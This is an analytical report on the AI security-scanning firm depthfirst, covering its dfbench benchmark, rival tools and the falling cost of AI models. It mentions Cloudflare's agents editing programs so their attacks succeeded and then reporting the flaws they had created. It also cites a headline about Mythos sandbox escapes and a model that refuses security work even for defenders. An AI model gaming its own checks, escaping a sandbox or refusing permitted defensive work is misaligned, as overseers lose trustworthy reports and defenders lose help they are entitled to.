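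An unpopular format can still be dangerous, because the attacker who supplies the file also chooses its format. But the developers have a point about priorities. Large video services often build FFmpeg with only the formats they need, which leaves out the flawed code, so a volunteer might reasonably fix flaws in the H.264 code first.

Figures from Anthropic (2026) show that patching lags far behind discovery. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of those, or about 12%. The share is low partly because some reports were recent and patches take time. Of the findings that outside security firms reviewed, 94% were valid, so false alarms explain little of the gap among those. However, Anthropic sent nearly two-thirds of its reports to maintainers without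 that review, and it acknowledges that some may be wrong.

A report that nobody acts on can eventually make users less safe, because finders usually set a deadline after which they publish the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic allows 90 days plus a further 45. If a volunteer team receives more reports than it can handle, attackers may be able to read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In May, Risky Bulletin, a security newsletter, carried the view of someone who doubted that the open-source community could cope with what was coming. The Hacker News reported that even Google, which has paid staff, changed its reward programme after a flood of AI-generated reports.

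The strongest argument for the reports is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them. Ohfeld and Schwartz list five teams that independently found the same two critical NGINX flaws in time for November's disclosure. If five honest teams can do that, a criminal group probably can too, and it would not tell the maintainers. Slowing down the reports would spare maintainers some work, but attackers would keep working at the same pace.

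Good reports can also greatly improve a project. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools had led to two or three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months. Most were for ordinary bugs, and perhaps a dozen or so of the findings were vulnerabilities with their own CVEs. He finds the tools helpful and says the security reports he now receives are numerous and mostly good. But curl is unusually well run, and the lone, tired maintainer of a neglected library might have a very different experience.

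A report that comes with a tested patch is easier to accept. FFmpeg's developers publicly thanked Anthropic in April for sending patches that worked, and they applied depthfirst's patches in May. By sending patches, depthfirst did roughly what the developers had been asking for. Somebody still has to review each patch, because an outsider's fix may stop the crash but break something else. At $100 an hour, one hour of review for each of the 21 flaws would cost $2,100, about twice what depthfirst spent to find them.

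Credits for a scanning platform lower the cost of finding flaws, which is already the cheaper part of the job, although the platform's patches help with the rest. Paying for maintainers' time would do more to reduce the backlog. GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes a joint commitment of $12.5 million by GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI to Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme that helps maintainers fit AI security tools into their normal work. Divided among the 680 projects on Anthropic's list, that would be about $18,000 each, enough for roughly 180 hours of an engineer's time at the same rate.

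## The second model, dfs-large1, and the dfbench benchmark

depthfirst previewed dfs-large1, its second in-house model, on 30 July 2026. The name suggests that the company had followed its March plan to train a larger base model. On 19 August it published dfbench, a benchmark it had built to compare such models with those of the general AI labs. The July scores for dfs-large1 came from an earlier subset of the benchmark's detection task. depthfirst had since added more types of software and more types of flaw, so the July and August numbers don't match. dfs-large1 appears on the August chart beside 19 models from other companies, but depthfirst does not discuss its result in the accompanying text or describe its base model and training there.

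depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can’t Bet on One Model*, from June, sets out the reason for having such a model at all. Within a few months, one of the best security models had become available only to selected organisations, then had begun to behave differently depending on who was asking, and had finally come under export controls. depthfirst does not name the model. A company whose scanner relied on it could have lost the scanner overnight. depthfirst therefore sends each task to whichever available model does it best, and also trains its own, which customers can use directly after an identity check.

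The argument is good if the model starts from published weights, as dfs-mini1 did, because nobody can take back a file that depthfirst has already downloaded. But the customer still depends on a supplier, which is now depthfirst, and a fallback is only worth having if it is nearly as good as the model it replaces.

The company also added products after the round. Dependency Firewall, launched in June, checks open-source packages before installation, because a malicious package can run a script as soon as it is installed. According to depthfirst's *Introducing Dependency Firewall*, the service examines each new package version when it comes out by reading the code, running it and looking for anything odd about the publisher. When a developer or coding agent requests a package, the service allows it, holds it for review or blocks it. Customers can also refuse packages below a certain age and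 overrule the service's verdicts. Members of the Open Defense Initiative get the service too. By July depthfirst also listed its test attacks on running applications as a separate product, and by August it had released an editable threat model, which describes what an attacker could reach in a given system and what would count as harm.

### Why CyberGym Level 1 no longer separates models

In January depthfirst advertised a record result on CyberGym. By the summer it wanted the industry to stop relying on Level 1, the version of the test that most companies quote.

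*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In Level 1, the agent receives a description of a vulnerability and the unpatched code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The best combinations of agent and model scored about 20% in June 2025. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that the best single model at launch, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%, that Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026, and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%.

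A benchmark score can stop being informative before it reaches 100%. depthfirst examined failed attempts and found that some had little to do with the agent's ability. In these cases, the harness interfered, the crash report differed from the expected one, the description of the flaw did not match the patch, or the agent's input triggered a different bug. In a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Brumley traces a weakness of such tests to the assumption that a program contains one relevant vulnerability. Real programs can contain several, and an agent may trigger the easiest one.

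On a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, the difference between 90% and 95% is about 75 tasks. Luck in the choice of tasks would not explain a gap that large, since it moves a score near 90% by only about a point and a half either way. Faulty tasks could explain it if one company had tuned its system to their quirks and another had not. depthfirst does not estimate how many tasks are faulty, so the highest score a system could legitimately reach is unclear.

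Even a perfect CyberGym score would not cover most of a security team's work. In a Level 1 task built on the invoice flaw, the agent would be told that the invoice page fails to check ownership, then asked to fetch somebody else's invoice. It would not have to find the flaw itself, and false alarms elsewhere would not lower its score. CyberGym has no flaws of this type, because all its tasks come from C and C++ projects in Google's fuzzing service.

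CyberGym has a harder setting, Level 0, that gives the agent less help, but companies seldom publish results for it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is also harder. It asks agents to find a flaw, prove it and patch it, using 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. depthfirst praises it but notes that it still covers few languages and types of bug. depthfirst has something to gain from retiring the original CyberGym because it is about to publish its own benchmark, but the rise in scores from 20% to over 90% in about a year strongly supports its case.

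### What dfbench contains

In dfbench, an agent gets code with no hint about what is wrong with it. The code comes from open-source projects with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and depthfirst returns each project to a state before the fix. Its researchers review each example and reject any they cannot reproduce cleanly.

| | CyberGym Level 1 | dfbench |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 1,507 | 910, in 253 examples |
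| What the agent knows in advance | A description of the flaw | Nothing about the flaw, in the detection task |
| Languages of the vulnerable code | C and C++ | 17, including Python, Go, Rust and Solidity |
| Are false alarms counted? | No | Yes, in one of three tasks |
| Are the examples public? | Yes | No |

Examples have 3.6 known vulnerabilities on average, so an agent cannot stop after finding the first. The median repository has 2,169 files, and 15% of the examples involve repositories with more than 10,000. The vulnerabilities fall into 27 classes, from memory errors to common weaknesses in websites and smart contracts. According to depthfirst, 57% of the vulnerabilities require reasoning across at least three parts of a system.

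Because the vulnerabilities are public, an agent could look up the answer or remember it. To prevent lookups, depthfirst cuts off network access and removes references to the patch, along with the repository's later history, which contains the fix. To catch memorisation, the company ran every example on frontier models and discarded any example where an agent cited a CVE number or named a flaw without opening the file that contained it.

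That check catches only obvious recall. A model that remembers a flaw, opens the right file and then describes the flaw in its own words looks exactly like a model that worked it out. The check covered "the frontier models", but depthfirst does not say whether it also ran the check on dfs-large1 or how it kept these vulnerabilities out of that model's training data, though both points would be easy to clarify. For dfs-mini1, it had at least said that the training set contained no EVMbench audits.

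### Detection, and a flaw spread over three repositories

The detection task measures recall. depthfirst gives an easy example from Steeltoe, a library for building web services. Steeltoe reserves some management pages for a private port, a numbered entrance that outsiders should not be able to use. The code checks which port a visitor came through by reading the port number from the request's header. The visitor writes that header, so she can enter through the public port and claim to have used the private one. The whole mistake is visible in one repository, and an agent that traces where the port number comes from will find it.

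About 15% of the vulnerabilities need information from more than one repository. depthfirst's example comes from Rancher, a program for managing large groups of servers, where a stranger could crash the management service without logging in. The flaw has a part in each of three repositories:

| Repository | What the code does | Why it might look harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Makes the list of login providers available without a login | People may need to see the list before they log in |
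| API | Allows requests to change entries in that list | An administrator may need to change them |
| Authentication | Handles a change with a function that calls itself | Only trusted administrators would seem able to reach it |

When the stranger sends a change, the function keeps calling itself until it uses up the memory set aside for such calls, and the service crashes. An agent that reads only the authentication code would see the bug but not that outsiders can reach it. If it reads only the core code, it would find a public page without learning that visitors can change anything there. To report the flaw, the agent has to connect facts from each repository, and dfbench gives it credit once, for the complete chain.

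This represents a large company's software better than a single file or repository does. It is also the kind of problem depthfirst designed its platform to solve, since the platform begins by mapping how a customer's services call each other.

### Estimating precision from quiet files

EVMbench leaves out precision because a report that matches no known flaw may still be correct. In dfbench's validation task, depthfirst tries to avoid this problem by counting only reports about files where another flaw is unlikely to be found.

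depthfirst chooses projects with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it. From these, it selects files that had a flaw disclosed and repaired, then went nine months without another reported flaw or any changes. A published flaw attracts other researchers to the same spot, so somebody would probably have found a second flaw if there were one. depthfirst tests the agent on the version that still has the first flaw. It counts any report about that file as false unless it matches a known flaw, and ignores reports about other files.

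Suppose an agent makes 12 reports on a program. Two concern the quiet file, and one of those describes the known flaw, so its measured precision is 50%. If the ten reports about other files are all false, its precision over the whole program is about 8%. depthfirst calls its method "a reasonable lower bound on precision" because some of the reports it treats as false may be real. That holds for the quiet files, but a customer who scans a whole repository could easily see lower precision than the benchmark measures, because every quiet file contains a real flaw and most files in a repository do not.

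To test the idea of quiet files, depthfirst collected public records of 11,965 vulnerabilities, no two from the same repository, and looked for later reports about the same file. It counted a second flaw only if the faulty lines were already there when the first flaw was fixed, and found 425. The raw share, 3.6%, is too low, because some of the first flaws were repaired recently and a second has had little time to come out. The company therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when they have followed some patients for longer than others. It produces S(t), the share of files with no second report after t days. The risk that a quiet file still hides a flaw is then:

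*risk = 1 − (1 − π) ÷ S(t)*

Here π is the chance that a file with one known flaw also contained a second from the start. Files without a second flaw make up 1 − π of the total, and all of them stay quiet. Dividing by S(t) gives their share of the quiet files, and the remaining quiet files hide something. Nobody can measure π, so depthfirst assumed 0.1. The calculation is easier to follow with 100 files, of which eight have had a second report, so that S(t) is 0.92:

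| | If π = 0.1 | If π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Files that had a second flaw | 10 | 20 |
| Second flaws reported so far | 8 | 8 |
| Quiet files | 92 | 92 |
| Quiet files that still hide a flaw | 2 | 12 |
| Risk | 2% | 13% |

The evidence is the same in both columns, but the risk is six times higher in the second. Under either assumption the risk falls as more second flaws are found, and depthfirst concludes that the value of π does not matter. It doesn't affect whether waiting longer makes a file safer, but it does affect how many real discoveries the benchmark will mark as false alarms, because that number depends on the level of the risk.

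The decision to use popular projects also depends on π. depthfirst found that the risk falls faster in them, but it assumed the same π for popular and obscure projects. More second reports can mean that fewer flaws are left, or that there were more to begin with. Suppose eight in 100 files from popular projects have had a second report, and five in 100 from obscure ones. If π is 0.1 for both, the risk is 2% for the popular files and 5% for the others. If π is 0.2 for the popular projects alone, their risk is 13%, which makes them the worse choice.

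depthfirst's curve for projects with at least 20,000 stars starts near 8% and drops below 2% only after about 500 quiet days, well beyond the nine months that the benchmark requires. The description of the same chart puts the long-run risk for all projects together near 1%, and for the very popular ones between 1.4% and 2.2%. That ordering is the opposite of what the method needs, though the description may belong to an earlier version of the analysis.

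A more basic problem is that the records mostly show how fast people found flaws before they used AI agents to search. depthfirst acknowledges that the calendar year may matter. NGINX Rift went unnoticed for 18 years, so nine months without a report cannot mean much for flaws like it.

### How far the manual review helps

depthfirst did not rely on the formula alone. During the first few agent runs, a security researcher checked every report that fell outside the list of known flaws. The researcher traced the attack through the code, worked out what an attacker could really control, and read the project's security policy to see whether the result would count as harm. After the first round of corrections, measured precision had moved by less than 5%, and later rounds turned up no further real flaws.

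This is much better evidence than the formula. Precision depends only on what the agents report, so flaws they miss do not affect it, and checking every report measures it directly. For the runs that depthfirst reviewed, the assumption about π hardly matters.

A later, stronger model might find a real flaw that the earlier agents missed, and the benchmark will count it as a false alarm unless somebody reviews that report too. This could happen more often as models improve. The reviewers work for depthfirst, and many of their decisions are matters of judgement, such as whether an attack needs conditions so unusual that it is not worth reporting.

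In one false alarm the company describes, an agent was examining code that saves copies of web pages in memory and labels each copy only with the page's path. The agent correctly identified that all software in one process shares this store. It then found a test in which two applications run in one process, and reported that one application could send out the other's pages. But it never checked whether that would cross a real security boundary. Sending out the wrong pages would be a serious leak if two rival companies shared the process, but probably an ordinary bug if one company owned both applications.

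The validation task has only 27 examples, too few to measure any one model's precision closely. Suppose a model makes two reports about the quiet file in each example, and 27 of the 54 are right. Its measured precision is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. The gap between two models' scores would have to be large to matter to a buyer. A pattern across many models is more trustworthy, since chance would have to shift all their scores in the same direction to produce it.

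### Updating an earlier scan

Programmers pushed 986 million changes to GitHub in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. A complete scan after each one would cost about $300 million even at 30 cents a scan, so a practical tool has to reuse the results of its previous scan. dfbench's third task, differential analysis, measures whether an agent can do this.

The agent receives an older version of a program with a list of its known vulnerabilities, and sometimes notes on how the parts fit together. It then gets a newer version and has to say which of the old flaws remain, which the developers have fixed, and what is new. The score is macro recall, the plain average of the agent's recall in these three groups:

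| | Flaws in the group | Correctly identified | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Closed | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| New | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Macro recall | | | 60% |

In this invented example, the agent got 12 of 17 right, or 71%, but its macro recall was lower because it did badly in the two smaller groups. An agent that repeated the old list would score 100% on the kept flaws and 0% on the other two groups, for a macro recall of 33%.

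depthfirst found that models did worse on this task when they were set to think for longer. They reasoned so hard about flaws that the developers had already fixed that they persuaded themselves something must still be wrong. That would be annoying in daily use. A developer who has just repaired the invoice page does not want to see the same warning again next week.

The "new" group may include old flaws. depthfirst requires only that these flaws were missing from the older version's list, and did not check that they were missing from its code. An agent can therefore earn credit for finding an old flaw that the list left out. Finding one is still useful, but it repeats the detection task.

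### Higher recall, lower precision

depthfirst's detection chart runs from 20% to 70% recall and from $0.30 to $100 per task, so even the best of the 20 models probably missed around 30% of the known flaws. At those prices, one pass through all 253 examples would cost between about $76 and $25,300. The chart includes models newer than those in the text, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that depthfirst has kept it up to date.

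On detection, the text describes two general models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, as strong, and Luna as very cheap for its quality. It describes a third, xAI's Grok 4.5, as a reasonable compromise between performance and cost. depthfirst makes no such claim there for dfs-large1. That restraint is to its credit, and a change from March, when the company led with its victory over the frontier models.

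The order tended to reverse on the validation task. Models with higher recall had lower precision, mainly because they reported more flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol kept writing down possible flaws and going back to uncertain parts of the code. Its reports looked plausible, but many relied on unlikely conditions or a mistaken view of whom the software trusts, or described something that would do hardly any harm. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash usually stopped after one or two ideas, so it had fewer chances to be wrong.

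Training for recall had also made dfs-mini1 over-report, but general models evidently do so without depthfirst's reward. The pattern is not universal. In Semgrep's August test, Mythos missed most flaws but was usually right about those it reported, much like Gemini 3.6 Flash here. One likely reason for the over-reporting is that depthfirst gave every agent a generous search budget, which a thorough model will use. The trade-off may therefore depend as much on the instructions and the budget as on the models.

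The stronger model may still be the better choice for a buyer, because a filter can remove false alarms afterwards but cannot recover a flaw that the model never reported. Nethermind's filter removed most of the excess with little loss of recall. A model that reports more will often beat one that reports less if it is paired with a good filter that is cheap to run. As remedies, depthfirst suggests more elaborate harnesses, more context and stronger reasoning, and it recommends its own threat-model product as a way to provide context.

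### A test designed by a seller

depthfirst chose the examples, decided which reports were false, ran the models and sells one of them. It also sells the filter that the results suggest customers need. None of this means that the results are wrong, and the company disclosed more about its method than it had for dfs-mini1. But each choice could have tilted the comparison a little, even with honest intentions.

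The harness is the clearest case. Unless it states otherwise, depthfirst used its own harness for every model. This is fair in one sense, because only the model varies. But depthfirst trained dfs-mini1 together with its security harness, and if it did the same with dfs-large1, that model was tested in a harness it had trained with, while the others were not. The EVMbench results had already shown that the harness affects a model's score. Customers also buy complete systems. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says of MDASH, its own multi-model scanner, "The model is one input. The system is the product." A general model might do better in its maker's harness than it did in depthfirst's.

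On the other hand, depthfirst joined the labs' trusted-access programmes, so the models did not refuse its requests. A customer without that access might find that a frontier model declines part of the work, and would then get less from it than the chart implies.

Keeping the examples private makes it harder for future models to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenZeppelin found the wrong labels in EVMbench only because it could read the examples. depthfirst says its own review exposed missing vulnerabilities, duplicates and wrong labels, as one would expect in a set of 910, and there may be other errors that its staff did not notice.

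The comparison among general models is probably sound, because depthfirst has little reason to favour GPT-5.6 Luna over Grok 4.5 and says that its detection results broadly agree with other benchmarks. The position of dfs-large1, however, needs outside confirmation. depthfirst could get it without publishing the full test by letting an independent laboratory run the private examples on dfs-large1 and its rivals, each in its maker's harness, and by releasing a few dozen old examples whenever it adds new ones.

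## Rivals, falling prices and new capital, April to December 2026

In March depthfirst reported that its small, cheap model had beaten every frontier model it tested on one benchmark. The makers of those models then released stronger ones almost every month, and several began selling agents that find and fix flaws. depthfirst had raised $120 million to compete with them. Whether that money is enough to keep a lead depends on whether the lead comes from a better model, a lower price, or a better system around other companies' models.

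### What the rivals released

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Over 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software by 22 May |
| 12 May | Microsoft's MDASH | Microsoft's engineers and a few customers | 88.45% on CyberGym and 16 new Windows flaws |
| 22 June | Full version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders | 85.6% on CyberGym |
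| 21 July | Google's CodeMender as a product, in preview | Google Cloud customers | 72 fixes to open-source projects during its research stage |

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before models like it became common. The count of 10,000 serious flaws comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and is probably a little generous. In a separate search of open-source code, reviewers rechecked 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Mozilla's results are more impressive. It fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

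Anthropic then widened access. About 150 more organisations joined in June, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October the company reorganised its security programmes into three levels of access.

Microsoft's MDASH is a harness that runs more than 100 agents on several models. Some agents look for flaws, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to trigger it. In Microsoft's tests, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a practice driver, with no false alarms. It also found 27 of 28 known flaws in one Windows component and all seven in another. Microsoft designed the agents partly from past vulnerabilities and their patches, so old flaws may have been easier for them to find than new ones. The 16 new Windows flaws that MDASH found, four of them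 critical, are better evidence of its ability.

On CyberGym, MDASH used generally available models and scored about five points higher than Mythos, which few people could use. A good harness can evidently make up for a weaker model, though 100 agents probably use much more computing power per task than one. Six weeks later GPT-5.5-Cyber, working as a single model, scored about halfway between Mythos and MDASH.

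Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* later reported that a rebuilt MDASH scored 96.5% with the same models. This score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one. Frontier models already crash the program at least 95% of the time under that rule, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so the new score is of little use for judging the harness.

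OpenAI sells an agent named Codex Security. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the agent scanned over 30 million code changes in more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. Human reviewers marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also reports that its software judged over 500,000 findings to be fixed, but this is weaker evidence because flagged code can disappear when a developer rewrites it for another reason.

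Google's CodeMender tries an attack in a sandbox the customer controls, writes a tested fix, and has a model check that the change follows the customer's rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. depthfirst's platform works in much the same way, apart from the last step.

On 5 November, OpenAI introduced a successor to its security model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Five days later, Kovacs (2026) reported on the newest version of Mythos in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Anthropic described it as better at finding vulnerabilities.

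### Better at attacking than at finding

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence on Mythos. It combined about 15 security tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these tests measure exploitation, in which a model is given a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack.

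Epoch AI had no test of flaw discovery that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious CVEs that 21 organisations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The partners were also searching much harder than before, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

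The curl project is a useful test of Mythos because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in discovery was probably a lower rate of false alarms and a better sense of which flaws matter. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the common view of Mythos as better than other models at finding flaws is "just not true". In Semgrep's August test, Mythos had high precision but low recall, which fits Epoch AI's reading well.

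The labs were improving quickly, most of all at exploitation, which depthfirst relies on to make its reports trustworthy. Although depthfirst sells discovery, its platform confirms each suspected flaw by attacking the running application. A model that is better at writing attacks would confirm some real flaws that a weaker one cannot, so the platform would report more real flaws with no more false alarms.

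### What a specialist can still sell

Even the best general models miss a great deal. Vercel, a web-hosting company, published a test in July that Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, describe. Each model searches 50 files from one undisclosed open-source program for 231 flaws that people have confirmed. A judge model decides whether any other reports are real, and each result is the median of three runs. These are some of the 25 results:

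| Model and thinking setting | Flaws found, of 231 | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 71 | 30.7% | 96.3% | $55.98 |
| Claude Opus 5, highest | 65 | 28.1% | 88.0% | $127.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 49 | 21.2% | 94.3% | $17.95 |
| Kimi K3, high | 34 | 14.7% | 77.1% | $12.38 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 30 | 13.0% | 77.8% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest | 13 | 5.6% | 81.3% | $7.56 |

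The top model missed more than two-thirds of the flaws, so a better harness could still find many more. It also had the highest precision, whereas in depthfirst's dfbench, models with higher recall tended to raise more false alarms. The scoring may explain the difference, since Vercel's judge credits real flaws that are missing from the list.

The choice of model greatly affects the cost of finding flaws. Claude Opus 5 at its highest setting cost $1.97 for each flaw it found, GPT-5.6 Sol $0.79 and Grok 4.5 $0.19. A specialist that tests every new model and sends each task to a suitable one can save its customers from paying ten times too much. Ubl and Dodds also recommend mixing models, using cheap ones for frequent scans and expensive ones for occasional deep audits. Vercel stands to gain from that advice because it sells a service that connects customers to many companies' models.

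The same figures weaken the case for a model whose only advantage is its low price. By switching from Grok 4.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a company would find 41 more flaws for about $50 more, or $1.23 for each extra flaw. Few companies would leave a real vulnerability in their code to save that much. Price matters more for large codebases. Ubl and Dodds estimate that a production codebase can be 100 times as large as the test, so one full scan with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost over $5,000, too much for a company to repeat after every change.

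depthfirst can also sell steady access to AI models for security work. Vercel's results don't include Anthropic's Fable 5 because it declines security work, even for defenders. Google restricts Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version tuned for CodeMender, to governments and trusted partners. A small company may prefer to use a supplier with approved access and its own model rather than apply to each lab separately. This advantage shrinks whenever a lab relaxes its rules, as Anthropic did twice in 2026.

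A lab also has less reason than a specialist to offer its rivals' models. The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent* points out that Google called CodeMender "model-agnostic" when it ran only on Gemini, though Google promised to add other companies' models later in the year. Customers who expect the best model to keep changing would probably prefer a supplier with no favourite. depthfirst doesn't quite qualify either, because it trains its own models.

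The harness can also hold information about the customer that no general model has. One of the Windows components that Microsoft tested reads log files with a complicated layout. To prove a flaw in it, an agent must build a file that passes the format checks and still reaches the faulty code. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plug-in that encodes the layout, and they credit it with part of the system's high recall on that component. depthfirst's customers can supply some similar knowledge in plain English, such as who may see an invoice. Their descriptions would remain useful after a change of model.

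### Customers who build their own

A customer with good engineers may not need a supplier for any of this. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, began with about 450 lines of instructions for an agent to audit one repository. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the company turned them into a scanner for 128 repositories in about six weeks.

Cloudflare's system closely resembles depthfirst's. Some agents map the code and write a threat model, others hunt for one type of flaw at a time, and a separate agent tries to disprove each finding. When one repository contains a flaw, the system looks for ways to reach it from the repositories that use that code. Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and a different one to judge them, and can replace either.

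Cloudflare confirms a finding only if an attack works on the original code, because its agents had sometimes edited a program to make their attack succeed, then reported the flaw they had created. It also connected the static analyser Semgrep, but its hunting agents did not use it once in a month. depthfirst had to train dfs-mini1 to avoid such tools, but Cloudflare's agents had no such training.

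The numbers show how much sorting the system has to do:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw suspicions | 20,799 |
| Survived the attempt to disprove them | about 12,057 |
| After adding findings from a second harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low risk or sent to the wrong team | 1,154 |
| Left for engineers to fix | 7,245 |

Cloudflare does not claim a recall figure, and repeated scans keep finding new flaws.

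This is the most worrying evidence for depthfirst. Cloudflare, a customer, built much of the same product in six weeks and published the original instructions. But Cloudflare is a security company and had early access to Mythos. A bank or an online shop would struggle to copy the system, and would have to keep it running after the engineers who built it had left. Cloudflare also says the system is expensive to run, with one scan taking over 14 hours, and recommends cheaper, smaller harnesses for checking each change. depthfirst is more likely to lose the technology companies that would pay it the most than ordinary businesses that would struggle to build their own scanner.

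The labs are making that job easier. In May Anthropic began giving qualifying customers the tools it had used with Mythos, including a harness and a program that builds threat models. OpenAI let paying ChatGPT customers use Codex Security free for the first month, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*. Forrester had predicted this bundling.

General models also keep getting better at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, which was current in late May, found 13 of Vercel's 231 flaws. By late July its successor, Opus 5, found 65. Opus 5 may have found more partly because it worked for over two and a half hours, while Opus 4.8 stopped after 19 minutes. A harness that forced Opus 4.8 to keep working, as ABSENTIA does, might have closed some of the gap. Opus 5 needed less of this help, and as models learn to search thoroughly by themselves, harnesses that exist mainly to keep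 them on task will lose value.

depthfirst's own arguments sit awkwardly with each other here. In March it said that a winning company needed its own specialised model, but in June depthfirst warned against relying on any one model. Both can be true if its own model is only a fallback, or the cheapest choice for certain jobs, but that is worth much less than the lasting advantage that the March announcement described. If other companies' models win most of the tasks, depthfirst is mainly a harness company that also has a research team to pay for.

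depthfirst's *Cybersecurity's ChatGPT Moment*, written in the months after Mythos appeared, predicts that open-source models will match the security skills of the best closed ones within 6 to 12 months. That would give depthfirst a better base for its next model, but every competitor and customer could use the same base.

### How long a price advantage lasts

depthfirst said in March that dfs-mini1 did its work for 10 to 30 times less than the frontier models. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If depthfirst kept the same model at the same price, the general models would catch up after:

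*months = 12 × ln(cost advantage) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)*

If general models become 13 times cheaper each year, a 10-fold cost advantage on 31 March 2026 would disappear in about 11 months, around the end of February 2027. A 30-fold advantage would last about 16 months, until around the end of July 2027. By early December 2026, general models would already be about 5.5 times cheaper, which would reduce the advantage to between 1.8-fold and 5.4-fold.

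The result depends heavily on how fast cost falls. Roodman and Bye find that cost falls fastest just after a level of performance first becomes possible, perhaps because the first company to reach it can briefly charge extra. Estimates also vary between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another.

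| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | A 10-fold advantage lasts | A 30-fold advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Performance that has just become possible | 6 months | 9 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 11 months | 16 months |
| 4.7-fold | The same performance two years later | 18 months | 26 months |
| 3.2-fold | The slower of the two mathematics tests | 24 months | 35 months |

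Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so none of these rates is specific to security. In Vercel's results, GPT-5.5 at its medium setting found 24 flaws for $14.94. About three months after GPT-5.5's release, GPT-5.6 Terra found 23 for $5.15, roughly a third of the cost. At the average 13-fold rate of decline, the cost would have fallen by only about half. One pair of models is thin evidence, but it gives no reason to think that security work is getting cheaper more slowly than other work.

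The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because depthfirst can improve its models too. It built dfs-mini1 on open weights from OpenAI, and it can repeat the training on each better open model. Suppose depthfirst releases a new version every four months, the interval between dfs-mini1 and dfs-large1, and each starts out 10 times cheaper than the general models of its day. General models become about 2.4 times cheaper in four months, so the advantage would fall from 10-fold to about fourfold before each new release restored it.

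This works only if open models keep pace with closed ones. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that some open models were already finding bugs about as well as Mythos. But on Vercel's test a month later, the best open model, Kimi K3, found fewer than half as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol. Specialised training must also improve a strong model as much as it did a weak one. That seems unlikely, because gpt-oss-120b had a lot of room to improve at security, and its successors will already be better at it before depthfirst starts training them.

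depthfirst also benefits as a buyer, because its platform runs partly on other companies' models. At a 13-fold yearly fall, the scan of FFmpeg that cost it about $1,000 in the spring of 2026 would cost about $77 a year later, or the same $1,000 would pay for 13 scans. Competitors get the same saving, though, so customers will probably end up with most of it. Engineers' time is not getting cheaper at anything like that rate, and checking and fixing the findings will make up a growing share of the total cost.

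### Other companies that raised money

Investors still thought that companies other than the labs could win part of the market. RunSybil had announced its $40 million in funding 13 days before depthfirst's Series B. Later in the year Aikido, a Belgian company that scans customers' code and cloud systems, raised $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion. The round was over three times as much as depthfirst had raised in total, and the valuation was almost seven times the $580 million that investors had reportedly put on depthfirst.

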